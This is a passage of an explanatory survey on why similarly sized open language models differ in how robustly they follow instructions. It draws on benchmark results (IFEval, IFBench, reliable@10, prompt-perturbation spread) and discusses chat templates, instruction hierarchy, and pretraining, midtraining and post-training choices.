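# Why instruction-following robustness varies between similarly sized open models

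## What it means for a small open model to follow instructions robustly

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Small open models, which people can download and run on their own hardware, have roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters. Developers who build products on these models need them to follow instructions such as keeping to a length, avoiding a topic, or returning answers in a format that other software can read. Instruction-following robustness is how consistently a model follows an instruction when its wording, the surrounding prompt, or competing instructions change.

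*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that models with similar parameter counts can differ substantially in how robustly they follow instructions, so size cannot be the whole explanation. Other possible explanations are the text a model first learned from, the example conversations that taught it to act as an assistant, the later training that rewards better responses over worse ones, and the way testers measure the result. Weighing these explanations requires knowing how an instruction reaches a model, what counts as following it, and where in training a developer can affect the outcome.

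### How a conversation reaches the model

Suppose an online shop uses a 7-billion-parameter model in its website's chat window. The shop's developer writes a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation to govern the model's behaviour throughout: "You are a support assistant. Answer in at most 50 words." A customer then types a user message: "How do I return a pair of shoes?"

Software stores the system message and the user's message as two entries in a list, each with a role and some content. A model can only continue a single sequence of tokens, so a chat template, the fixed markup that belongs to each model, flattens the list into one sequence. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, gives an example with a system message that calls for pirate talk and a user's question about eating helicopters. The template for the model Zephyr-7B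 writes a marker for the system role, then the system text, then an end marker, and does the same for the user's question. It then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without this last marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

So the shop's rule reaches the model as a line of text in the same stream as everything else, set off by markers whose meaning the model learned in training. Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct were trained from the same base model but use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) mention in *IHEval* that some models do not support system messages and others do not distinguish them from user messages. In the second kind, the shop's rule has no more formal standing than the customer's question.

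### Three abilities behind one 50-word limit

If the assistant explains the return of the shoes in 38 words, it has met the stated word limit. The limit is a verifiable constraint because a short program can check it. Many reasonable instructions can't be checked this way. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a request to write in a funny tone, where nobody can say exactly what would count as compliance.

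Now the developer edits the system prompt to read "Keep every reply to fifty words or fewer." The shop's requirement is the same, so the replies should not change. A model is stable under rewording if it still complies, which success with the original sentence does not guarantee. Dong and colleagues test this with "cousin prompts", close variants of one original. They make these by rephrasing the prompt, by adding a compatible extra request as a distractor, or by slightly altering the constraint or the task, so that "at least 400 words" becomes "around 450 words". Only rephrasing is rewording in the strict sense, and most models handle it better than the other changes.

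Their measure, reliable@k, is severe. For a group of k cousin prompts it equals 1 if the model passes every one and 0 otherwise:

reliable@k = 1 if passed₁ + passed₂ + … + passedₖ = k, else 0.

The reported score is the average over all groups. With k = 10, each group contains the original prompt and nine variants. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, and it passed all ten prompts in 78.4% of the groups. If it had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt independently, it would have passed all ten in only about 66% of the groups (0.959 to the tenth power), so its failures seem to cluster in particular groups.

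In a pilot experiment from the same work, Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts with word limits and tested Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter open model, on every limit from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. They phrased each limit with "at least", "at most" and "around", which made 10,944 prompts. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could turn many passes into failures because the model generated different text, even though any response that satisfies the first limit also satisfies the second.

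The remaining ability is needed when a customer writes, "Explain your returns policy in at least 300 words," and no reply can satisfy both the customer and the shop. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) distinguishes instruction following, which is whether a model satisfies a given instruction, from instruction hierarchy, which is whose instruction prevails when two conflict. By the usual convention, system messages outrank user messages, followed by the conversation history and then tool outputs. A 300-word reply would therefore violate the system prompt even though it follows the customer's instruction perfectly.

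To keep the two apart, Zhang and colleagues run each task in three settings. Applied to the shop they look like this:

| Setting | Where the 50-word limit stands | What the customer asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | In the same user message as the question | Nothing that conflicts |
| Aligned | In the system prompt | Nothing that conflicts |
| Conflict | In the system prompt | At least 300 words |

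Moving the rule into the system prompt causes any drop in compliance between the reference and aligned settings, and the competing request causes any further drop in the conflict setting. Without the reference setting, a tester could not tell whether a model disregards system prompts or is unable to keep to 50 words.

McCauley and colleagues also use requests that conflict with the system prompt indirectly, such as asking for "a couple of examples" when it forbids the word "example". Similarly, a customer who asks for every step of the returns process makes the length limit harder to follow without mentioning length.

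### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, each starting from the parameters produced by the previous one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The figures below are for the version of the 7-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

Pretraining used 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages supplied about three quarters of them, academic PDFs most of the rest, and computer code about 7%. By learning to predict the next token, the model picks up grammar, facts and the formats of many kinds of document. Ettinger and colleagues held back question-and-answer and chat data at this stage. Such data is too scarce to matter among trillions of tokens, and its outsized effect on test scores would have hidden the value of other sources. A model fresh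 from pretraining may well continue "Answer in at most 50 words" with another exam question, because another question often follows such a line on a web page.

**Midtraining** is shorter and uses more carefully selected data. Its 100 billion tokens included the best of the web text, mathematics, code, questions with answers and worked reasoning. About 6% of the tokens came from collections of instructions with responses. A further 50 billion tokens taught the model to handle long documents. The resulting base model has therefore already been trained on some instructions, though not yet to be an assistant.

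After midtraining, the model has still not been trained on the chat template. The team tried including the template's special markers in the midtraining instruction data, but the model then produced those markers during tests. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring software could no longer find the answers. Writing the same template in ordinary text lowered the score by only a few points. The team left the special markers for the next stage of training.

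**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to imitate responses paired with prompts, using about 2.27 million pairs in this case. About 359,000 of these dealt with precise instructions. For those, the team had a larger model write the responses, checked each one with a program, and kept only those that passed. During this stage, the markers acquire their meaning and the model shifts from continuing documents to answering people.

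**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, raising the probability of the better response relative to the worse. For the shop, a pair might contain a clear 45-word reply and a rambling 90-word one. The contrast can teach a model something that imitation does not. When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned their model further on responses from the larger Qwen3 32B, the model got worse, but the same responses became useful when paired with poorer ones.

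**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** supplies no responses at all. The model writes its own, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more probable. In the version that Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built for output constraints, the model writes 16 responses to each prompt. For a prompt with n constraints the reward is

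R = Σᵢ vᵢ · mᵢ · wᵢ, for i = 1 to n,

where vᵢ is the checker's reward for constraint i, and mᵢ and wᵢ are a multiplier and a weight that the developer sets. A reply that keeps to 50 words but forgets a required bullet list can thus earn part of the reward. Whether the shoes get returned does not enter into it.

Not every model goes through all of these stages, so two models with 7 billion parameters may have been trained very differently. Ettinger and colleagues note that two recent open projects, OpenThoughts3 and S1, stopped after SFT, while SmolLM3 added DPO but no reinforcement learning. They also trained a variant of their own model with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

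### IFEval and IFBench

The two benchmarks that recur in this literature both use a program to check whether a model meets a stated requirement.

IFEval came first. Zhou and colleagues defined 25 types of verifiable constraint, such as length limits, required or forbidden words, a given number of bullet points, output in JSON (a data format), no commas, and everything in capitals. To write the benchmark's 541 prompts, they attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to a simple task, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and then to rephrase the remaining prompts, and reviewed the results by hand. They varied the wording because, if every length limit used the same sentence, a high score might reflect familiarity with that sentence.

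One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, requests the name, location and year, and ends "Use less than 487 words." The check amounts to a single line:

`passed = count_words(response) < 487`

The sample response, which names John Gamgee, London and 1876, passes easily, but so would the one-word reply "Nobody", because the program checks only the word count, not the facts or the three requested items. Under the strictest common score, a prompt with several constraints counts as passed only if the response passes every check. IFEval therefore measures little of a response's quality, a limitation that Dong and colleagues acknowledge for their own extension of it. They argue that a response must satisfy the constraints to follow the whole prompt, which is a fair but limited defense.

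A more serious problem is that the 25 types are public, so developers can train on them. Pyatkin and colleagues cite the technical report for NVIDIA's large model Nemotron-4 340B, which describes generating training data from IFEval's own list of constraints. A high score may therefore reflect practice on those types rather than a general ability to follow constraints.

IFBench tests models on 58 constraints that do not occur in IFEval. Some were collected from people who use language models, others were written to cover basic skills, and all can be checked in code. They fall into seven groups: counting, ratios, words, sentences, format, copying, and custom tasks. One constraint requires two declarative sentences for every question, and another requires every Nth word to be in French. Apart from the custom tasks, the constraints are attached to requests held back from the public release of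 WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Human annotators checked that each request and constraint were compatible. The benchmark has 300 prompts.

Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that the novel constraints are somewhat artificial. Few businesses need a reply made only of words whose lengths are prime numbers. But a model that has learned to follow constraints in general should satisfy some of these, while one that has only practiced 25 types may not. Researchers still use the two benchmarks together. For example, *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports results on both and on a third, FollowBench, which uses another language model to judge requirements that code cannot check, such as style.

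### Open weights and open histories

People often use "open" for two kinds of downloadable model. An open-weight model comes with its trained parameters and perhaps little more. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. Olmo 3, Apertus and Stanford's Marin are fully open. Qwen3 32B is open-weight, and its developers did not release its base model.

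Researchers can measure an open-weight model's behaviour and train it further, but they can't see its earlier training, and that can spoil an experiment. If a little reinforcement learning greatly improves the model's score, it may have taught the model something new, or it may have brought out material already in the midtraining data, possibly including the test itself. Ettinger and colleagues cite experiments in which spurious rewards worked as well as correct ones, and others in which fixing the prompt template helped more than reinforcement learning did.

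With a fully open model, a researcher can search the training data for such material. The researcher can also run an ablation at any stage of training, changing one ingredient and keeping the rest fixed. The comparison of instruction data with and without chat markers was an ablation.

Even people who are allowed to retrain a model may not have the resources to do it. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million, most of it for the base model. Developers don't repeat such a run to test each dataset. Ettinger and colleagues typically tested a candidate dataset for midtraining by mixing 5 billion tokens of it with 5 billion tokens of web text, training briefly on the mixture, and comparing the result with a run on web text alone. They then tried the promising datasets together in full 100-billion-token midtraining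 runs.

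## How far models of the same size differ

Developers test their models with their own prompts, settings and scoring rules, so scores from different reports are hard to compare. Comparisons are more meaningful when one team tests every model, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3 Instruct, their 7-billion-parameter model that answers without writing out its reasoning. They compared it with six other open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: three of Alibaba's Qwen models, IBM's Granite, the Swiss model Apertus, and their own earlier OLMo 2. The scores below are averages over three runs. The last column gives results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

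| Model | IFEval | IFBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 87.8 | 34.0 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 86.3 | 29.3 | 80.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 85.6 | 32.3 | 69.1 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 77.5 | 22.3 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.4 | 28.4 | 77.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 72.2 | 26.7 | 61.6 |
| Apertus 8B | 71.4 | 22.1 | 62.7 |

Some of these differences are due to chance. The margin of error is three to four points for an IFEval score, which is based on 541 prompts, and about five points for an IFBench score, which is based on 300. Averaging three runs reduces the randomness from a model's replies, but not the error from the limited number of prompts. The top three models on IFEval are therefore roughly tied, as are the bottom three, but the gap of 12 to 16 points between the two groups is much too large to be due to chance.

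On IFBench, whose constraints do not occur in IFEval, even the best model fails two thirds of the prompts. The models rank similarly on both benchmarks, except that Granite beats Qwen2.5 by four points on IFEval and trails it by six on IFBench. Part of Granite's IFEval score may come from training on that benchmark's 25 public constraint types, although a six-point difference on 300 prompts could also be chance.

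Differences in general capability do not fully explain the gaps in instruction following. Qwen2.5 7B scores eight points higher than Olmo 3 on MMLU, which tests knowledge, but twelve points lower on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as word limits.

Ettinger and colleagues also ran the same tests on larger models. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus scored 70.4 on IFEval, slightly below the 8-billion-parameter version. Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, scored 62.1, below every small model in the table, while its successor Gemma 3 scored 85.4 at the same size. OLMo 2 did improve with size, from 72.2 at 7 billion parameters to 85.8 at 32 billion. The team left out Essential AI's Rnj-1 Instruct because their scores for it differed from the developer's own. Rnj-1 tended to write code even in reply to IFEval prompts.

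### Changing the prompt and keeping the task

IFEval and IFBench give each model one wording of each request. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, examined what happens when the prompt changes and the task stays the same. They compared ten open models of 1.0 to 7.6 billion parameters, all trained to act as assistants, on five tasks:

- SST-2: deciding whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative
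- MNLI: deciding how one sentence bears on another, for example whether it follows from it
- AG News: sorting news items by topic
- ARC-Challenge: school science questions with four options
- MMLU-Pro: harder exam questions with ten options

These tasks test whether a model keeps doing the same job when a developer describes the job differently. This is a narrower question than whether the model obeys constraints, and none of the tasks involves word limits or forbidden words.

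Every model answered the same 500 examples per task under five versions of the prompt, always choosing the most probable next token rather than sampling. For the multiple-choice questions, the plainest version gives the question followed by "Answer with only the letter of the correct option." The other four put the instruction before the question, show three solved examples first, drop the instruction and end with "The answer is:", or ask for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The sorting tasks use similar versions, but one changes the output format instead of asking for reasoning.

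Prompt-perturbation spread is the difference between a model's best and worst results on a task:

spread = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy

A model that gets 92% right with its best prompt and 84% with its worst has a spread of 0.08. Karmakar and Chatterjee excluded the reasoning and output-format variant from this calculation because their scoring program misread many of the step-by-step answers.

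| Model | Parameters (billions) | SST-2 | AG News | MNLI | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0 | 0.202 | 0.414 | 0.110 | 0.036 | 0.098 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.0 | 0.296 | 0.464 | 0.160 | 0.144 | 0.176 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 | 0.398 | 0.456 | 0.008 | 0.110 | 0.056 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.1 | 0.028 | 0.610 | 0.402 | 0.084 | 0.054 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 0.270 | 0.536 | 0.110 | 0.064 | 0.098 |
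| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | 0.084 | 0.374 | 0.030 | 0.106 | 0.046 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.0 | 0.456 | 0.494 | 0.254 | 0.156 | 0.370 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distill-Qwen-7B | 7.0 | 0.916 | 0.754 | 0.538 | 0.260 | 0.568 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2 | 0.500 | 0.374 | 0.254 | 0.014 | 0.104 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.6 | 0.096 | 0.236 | 0.218 | 0.188 | 0.048 |

The rank correlation between model size and spread was negative, as expected if larger models are steadier, on only one of the five datasets, AG News (−0.244). It was 0.015 on ARC-Challenge, 0.261 on SST-2, 0.304 on MMLU-Pro and 0.474 on MNLI. None of these correlations is statistically significant, but with only ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 in either direction to be significant. The audit could easily have missed a moderate benefit from size, but probably not a strong one.

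These figures also depend heavily on the DeepSeek model, which its developer trained to reason before answering and which has the highest spread on every task. Without it, the correlation drops to about 0.12 on SST-2 and to about −0.44 on AG News. Its spread may reflect the test as much as the model, since Karmakar and Chatterjee allowed only 32 tokens for an answer, and a model that starts by reasoning may reach that limit before it answers.

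Phi-4-mini and Mistral-7B differ widely even without that outlier. On SST-2, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini has a spread of 0.084 (95% confidence interval 0.050 to 0.120). Mistral-7B has nearly twice as many parameters and a spread of 0.500 (0.448 to 0.546). Most of Mistral's loss comes from the prompt that moves the instruction away from the sentence to be judged. Among models closer in size, the spreads of Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B differ by a factor of sixteen on the same task.

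Which models look robust depends on the task. Qwen-2.5-3B has the lowest spread on SST-2 but the second highest on both AG News and MNLI, so the SST-2 column isn't a general ranking of robustness. A low spread can also mean that a model does badly with every prompt. Mistral-7B has the lowest spread on MMLU-Pro, 0.014, but its accuracy there is only about 0.28.

Related models may behave alike. Both Qwen-2.5 models are steady on SST-2, and both Gemma models vary more than most on ARC-Challenge. Karmakar and Chatterjee warn against reading much into this because, with one or two models per family, they cannot tell whether a pattern comes from the family, the training recipe (the data and stages a developer used), or the particular models they happened to choose.

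### Ten versions of the same request

Dong and colleagues built the IFEval++ benchmark to measure reliable@k. For each IFEval prompt, which contains verifiable constraints, it adds nine cousin prompts: three rephrase the original, three add a distractor, and three alter a constraint or the task. A language model wrote the cousin prompts, and a second model used the code of the scoring functions to screen for prompts that the code could not score fairly. In a trial on 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts, the second model caught 2,997.

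The team also fixed some faults in IFEval. For example, one original prompt required the letter "o" to appear at least six times, but the program checked that it appeared fewer than six times.

They tested 46 models, 26 of them open. In the table below, the column for rephrasings gives the share of groups in which a model passed the original and all three rephrasings, while reliable@10 requires all ten prompts. The relative drop is the part of the IFEval score that disappears between the original prompts and reliable@10:

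relative drop = (IFEval accuracy − reliable@10) / IFEval accuracy

| Model | IFEval | Original and three rephrasings | reliable@10 | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 79.5 | 58.8 | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2 | 74.5 | 52.1 | 38.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.8 | 64.7 | 41.4 | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0 | 60.1 | 34.8 | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.5 | 55.1 | 34.0 | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 22.2 | 61.8% |

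Qwen3-0.6B has the largest relative drop of all 46 models, partly because a model that often fails single prompts will rarely pass ten in a row. Comparing the models of 7 and 8 billion parameters is more informative. Qwen3-8B leads Qwen2.5-7B by about 15 points on the original prompts and by 24 points on reliable@10. When Qwen3-8B passes an original prompt, it also passes all three rephrasings about 91% of the time, compared with 85% for Llama-3.1-8B and 82% for Qwen2.5-7B. The weaker models pass fewer original prompts and lose a larger share of those passes when only the wording changes.

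Dong and colleagues let models reason before answering where they could, which helped Qwen3 but not Llama-3.1 or Qwen2.5, so this comparison may not be quite fair. But Ettinger and colleagues ran Qwen3 8B without reasoning and still found it 13 points ahead of Qwen2.5 7B on IFEval, so reasoning explains little of the gap on the original prompts. It may explain more of the gap on reliable@10, for which neither team reports a comparable run without reasoning.

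Some inconsistency comes from random sampling rather than wording. Dong and colleagues also gave Qwen3-8B the same prompts repeatedly, with random sampling switched on, and counted a prompt as passed only if every run succeeded. The model scored 71.0 by that measure, compared with 87.6 on a single run. A model that fails one of ten similar prompts might therefore have failed one of ten identical ones too, but Qwen3-8B's lower score of 58.8 on varied prompts shows that changing the wording causes additional failures.

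Dong and colleagues call reliability a "second-order property", meaning that accuracy on the original prompts does not determine it. Gemma-3-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b pass nearly the same share of the original prompts (84.3% and 83.9%) but score 61.6 and 46.8 on reliable@10. This comparison is stronger evidence than the paper's best-known example, in which Gemma-3-27B ranks 17th among the open models on IFEval and 7th on reliable@10, because only 3.3 points, or about 18 prompts, separate 17th place from 7th on IFEval. Among the six small models in the table, however, accuracy and reliability give exactly the same order.

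Within the Qwen3 family, reliable@10 rises from 22.2 at 0.6 billion parameters to 58.8 at 8 billion, then levels off, with 61.2 at 14 billion and 55.3 at 32 billion. A difference in family can offset a large difference in size. Qwen2.5-7B does about as well as Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model with less than a quarter of its parameters.

Qwen2.5-7B's results are also a reason not to treat robustness as a single trait. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit, it was among the steadiest models on SST-2 and the steadiest on AG News. On reliable@10, however, it ranks 24th of the 26 open models. Sorting reviews consistently across several prompts is evidently a different skill from consistently meeting a word limit.

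### Small models of 2026

Newer models have raised the top scores, but models still differ. Wizwand's *Other on IFEval*, which collects scores from many papers, lists 89.8 for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and 87.1 for the 4-billion-parameter version. Mistral's 8-billion-parameter Ministral-3-R scores 70.06. JetBrains' Mellum 2 scores 69.1 after supervised fine-tuning and 76.5 after reinforcement learning.

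These figures come from different test setups, so small differences between them mean little. Wizwand's *Instruction on IFEval*, a second list from the same site, gives Qwen3.5-4B 89.8 instead of 87.1, which puts it slightly above Google's Gemma-4-E4B (88.5) rather than below it. LLM Reference, a similar site, includes a score from a more lenient version of IFEval's scoring and doesn't record which software produced it. Ministral-3-R's deficit of nearly 20 points is harder to explain this way, but only testing both models under one setup could show how much of it is real.

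### What a parameter count leaves out

Two models with the same parameter count may have had very different training. Parameter count is still a convenient way to group models, since it largely determines how much memory a model needs.

Models of the same size can be trained on very different amounts of text, which the parameter count doesn't show. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens are about 840 per parameter for the 7-billion-parameter model. However, more text does not guarantee better instruction following. Ettinger and colleagues report that their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen3 32B. An extended version of it, Olmo 3.1 Think, scored 93.8 on IFEval against 86.5 for Qwen3, and 68.1 on IFBench against 37.3. The two models also had different post-training, so the comparison shows only that something else can outweigh a large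 difference in the amount of text, not that pretraining is unimportant.

Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one, is another reason models of the same size differ. It lets a small model benefit from parameters it doesn't contain. For example, DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-distill-Qwen-7B by training a Qwen model on reasoning written by its much larger R1. On SST-2 its spread is 0.916, against 0.096 for Alibaba's own Qwen-2.5-7B. The two models have a common lineage and almost the same number of parameters, though the 32-token limit may have exaggerated the difference in spread.

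Distillation is often less visible than this. For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues replaced older example responses from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. In many of their preference pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the better response and Qwen3 0.6B the worse one. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way has learned from several other models, some far larger.

Finally, parameter count can be ambiguous. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters, but only about 3 billion are active for any one token. It needs the memory of a 30-billion-parameter model but does roughly the computation of a 3-billion-parameter one.

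In Dong and colleagues' tests, it scored 87.6 on IFEval and 57.1 on reliable@10, almost the same as the dense Qwen3-8B. That would look remarkably reliable for its active parameter count but ordinary for its total. Qwen3-235B-A22B, with 235 billion total parameters and 22 billion active, scored 56.6 on reliable@10, so having far more of both did not make it more reliable than the 8-billion-parameter model on this test.

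### Four possible explanations

Since size leaves so much unexplained, the differences must come from how developers train their models or how testers measure them. The main cause may be pretraining, if the text a base model learns from limits what later training can achieve. It may instead be the instruction-tuning data, which teaches a model what kinds of instruction to expect and how to follow them. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning may matter most, since they reward a model for complying and can penalise near misses that imitation leaves uncorrected. Much of the difference may also come from measurement, if the prompts, chat templates and scoring rules happen to suit some models better than others.

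## The view that pretraining decides

Most of the effort of training a language model goes into the base model. Ettinger and colleagues report that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) spent about 47 of the 56 days it took to train the larger Olmo 3 on the base model. People who hold the pretraining view start from this imbalance and argue that a model acquires nearly all of its abilities before post-training, which mostly brings them out. If they are right, Qwen3 8B follows instructions more reliably than Qwen2.5 7B mainly because Alibaba gave it a better base model.

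In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) hold a common, weaker version of the view, in which pretraining supplies the vast majority of a model's knowledge, while instruction tuning (SFT on instructions paired with responses) mainly teaches it to follow instructions and adopt a style of response. Instruction following would then come from post-training.

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) supports the bolder version. Earlier work had used only about 1,000 pairs of instructions and responses. Hewitt and colleagues trained base models on the responses alone, and the models followed instructions afterwards. Nothing in the fine-tuning data connected an instruction with its response, so that connection must have come from the base model. Models fine-tuned only to write poems from titles, or Python snippets from descriptions,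 also went on to answer other kinds of request. A simple set of rules that shifts a base model's next-token probabilities also made it follow instructions.

If so little training turns a base model into an assistant, the assistant's quality plausibly depends on the base model. But answering a request is easier than following every constraint in it. A model might learn in pretraining to answer a question about returning shoes, yet still need thousands of checked examples before it reliably answers in 50 words.

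### Instructions in the pretraining corpus

A base model can learn about instructions from ordinary text. Help pages put questions before answers and textbooks put exercises before solutions, so predicting the next token in them is already practice at responding. Developers can add more practice by rewriting documents as instructions with responses.

In *Instruction Pre-Training* (2024), Cheng, Gu and colleagues built a model that reads a raw document and writes instruction-response pairs about it. They generated 200 million pairs covering more than 40 kinds of task and added them to the pretraining text. Models trained from scratch on the enriched text were better base models. They also gained more from later instruction tuning, which suggests that post-training doesn't simply erase differences from pretraining.

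Patel and colleagues object that the questions in such datasets resemble academic tests and often make no sense without the source document ("What club does Helen like?"). Their method starts with about 18 million queries that people typed into chatbots, search engines and forums. A small model turns each query into a template by replacing its specific details with blanks. Another model matches each document with templates that the document could answer. A third fills in the blanks and writes a response, copying at least 80% of it from the document. A judging model then scores each instruction-response pair from one to five, and the team keeps those that score at least four. The method produced about 1.08 billion instructions from one large web corpus, and no template accounted for more than 0.09% of them.

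The team then trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch. Within each corpus, every model trained on the same number of tokens. The table gives results for MixEval, a selection of questions from academic benchmarks, and for MT-Bench-101, in which a language model grades responses to realistic requests out of ten. The last column shows how often a judging model preferred the response from the model trained on FineInstructions.

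| Corpus | Training text | MixEval | MT-Bench-101 | FineInstructions preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 billion tokens | Raw documents | 17.8 | 1.9 | 73.6% |
| 23 billion tokens | Instruction Pre-Training | 19.8 | 2.4 | 68.2% |
| 23 billion tokens | FineInstructions | 31.7 | 2.8 | – |
| 300 billion tokens | Raw documents | 24.0 | 3.5 | 63.6% |
| 300 billion tokens | Nemotron-CC questions and answers | 27.1 | 3.4 | 76.1% |
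| 300 billion tokens | FineInstructions | 33.0 | 3.9 | – |

The comparison with raw documents favors FineInstructions, since a model trained only on documents has seen few examples in the format of the tests. Patel and colleagues concede that the comparison may look mismatched and point to the other synthetic datasets, which have the same advantage. FineInstructions still beats Nemotron-CC's questions and answers by six points on MixEval, so the quality or variety of the instructions seems to matter, not just their presence.

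However, none of these benchmarks tests whether a model follows verifiable constraints. About half of the instructions descend from GooAQ, a collection of search-engine questions, which rarely include format requirements such as "exactly three bullet points". Patel and colleagues also found that a model pretrained on their pairs consistently writes long answers and assigns low probability to short ones. Post-training would have to correct this for a company that wants replies of at most 50 words.

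### Midtraining on instructions and reasoning

Adding such data during midtraining takes less compute, and Ettinger and colleagues ran an ablation at that stage. They trained on one of their trial mixtures for Olmo 3 with and without the instructions and worked reasoning, keeping the total at 100 billion tokens, and scored both base models before any post-training.

| Test of the base model | Without instructions and reasoning | With both |
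|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, science and mathematics | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 74.0 | 75.7 |
| Questions with written answers | 66.7 | 68.1 |
| Mathematics | 43.1 | 48.7 |
| Writing code | 23.3 | 24.4 |
| Filling gaps in code | 29.2 | 31.9 |
| Average | 48.8 | 50.7 |

Every score rose, with the largest gain in mathematics. Because the team removed instructions and reasoning together, the result can't show which of them helped. It is also weak evidence about compliance, since the tests measure knowledge, mathematics and code.

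In other trials, the team developed the mixture over five rounds and briefly trained the resulting models with SFT. Between the first and third rounds, the base models' average rose from 49.7 to 50.7, but the average after SFT barely moved, from 35.2 to 35.3. By the fifth round, the base average had reached 53.1 and the average after SFT 37.3. Almost none of the first one-point gain remained after SFT, but most of the later 2.4-point gain did. The mixtures differed in many ways at once, and an average over a whole test suite doesn't show how instruction following changed.

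Base scores have misled Ai2's developers before. In *OLMo 2 1B training lessons*, Nathan Lambert explains that the team released the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 after the rest of its family because its base model had middling scores and they didn't know it was good enough.

Midtraining can still change a base model a great deal. Ettinger and colleagues compared two deliberately lopsided mixtures of 100 billion tokens. One had extra web text, questions and instructions but no mathematics, code or worked reasoning. The other had extra mathematics, code and reasoning but no questions or instructions. The model trained on the first mixture scored 27.5 in mathematics and 78.1 in multiple-choice questions outside science, while the model trained on the second scored 60.8 and 69.6. The models were the same size, and midtraining used less than 2% as many tokens as pretraining. If instruction following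 shifts as easily, midtraining alone could produce gaps as large as those between small open models, but these trials didn't measure instruction following.

About 1.1 billion of Olmo 3's midtraining tokens come from Tülu 3, a collection that Ai2 had assembled for supervised fine-tuning. If these tokens improve instruction following, the result could support both the view that pretraining decides robustness and the view that instruction-tuning data do.

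### Distillation into the base model

Larger models now generate much of the text that a small base model is trained on. Ettinger and colleagues label more than half of Olmo 3's midtraining tokens as synthetic. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions into 5.9 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5 32B Instruct wrote reading-comprehension exercises about Wikipedia passages, and Qwen3 rewrote web pages about mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini generated some of the worked reasoning.

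In one of the team's short trial runs, adding the Reddit questions raised the score on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, from 55.6 with web text alone to 58.8. The score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, fell from 22.4 to 21.2. The benefit of this kind of distillation evidently depends on what the larger model writes about.

A more direct form of distillation trains the small model to match the probabilities that a larger model gives to every possible next token. These probabilities show which other tokens would have been reasonable, so each token carries more information than in ordinary text, which shows only the token that came next.

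With either method, a small model may pick up a larger model's way of answering before its own post-training begins. Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, for instance, had already been instruction-tuned when it wrote those exercises. FineInstructions limits this by copying most of each response from the source document, so its gains probably come more from the format of the data than from a larger model's prose.

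### More tokens, and when they do harm

Pretraining on more text makes a better base model, at least by the usual tests. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLMo-1B, an early 1-billion-parameter model from Ai2, improved on every task tested as pretraining went on, but that the trend reversed after fine-tuning.

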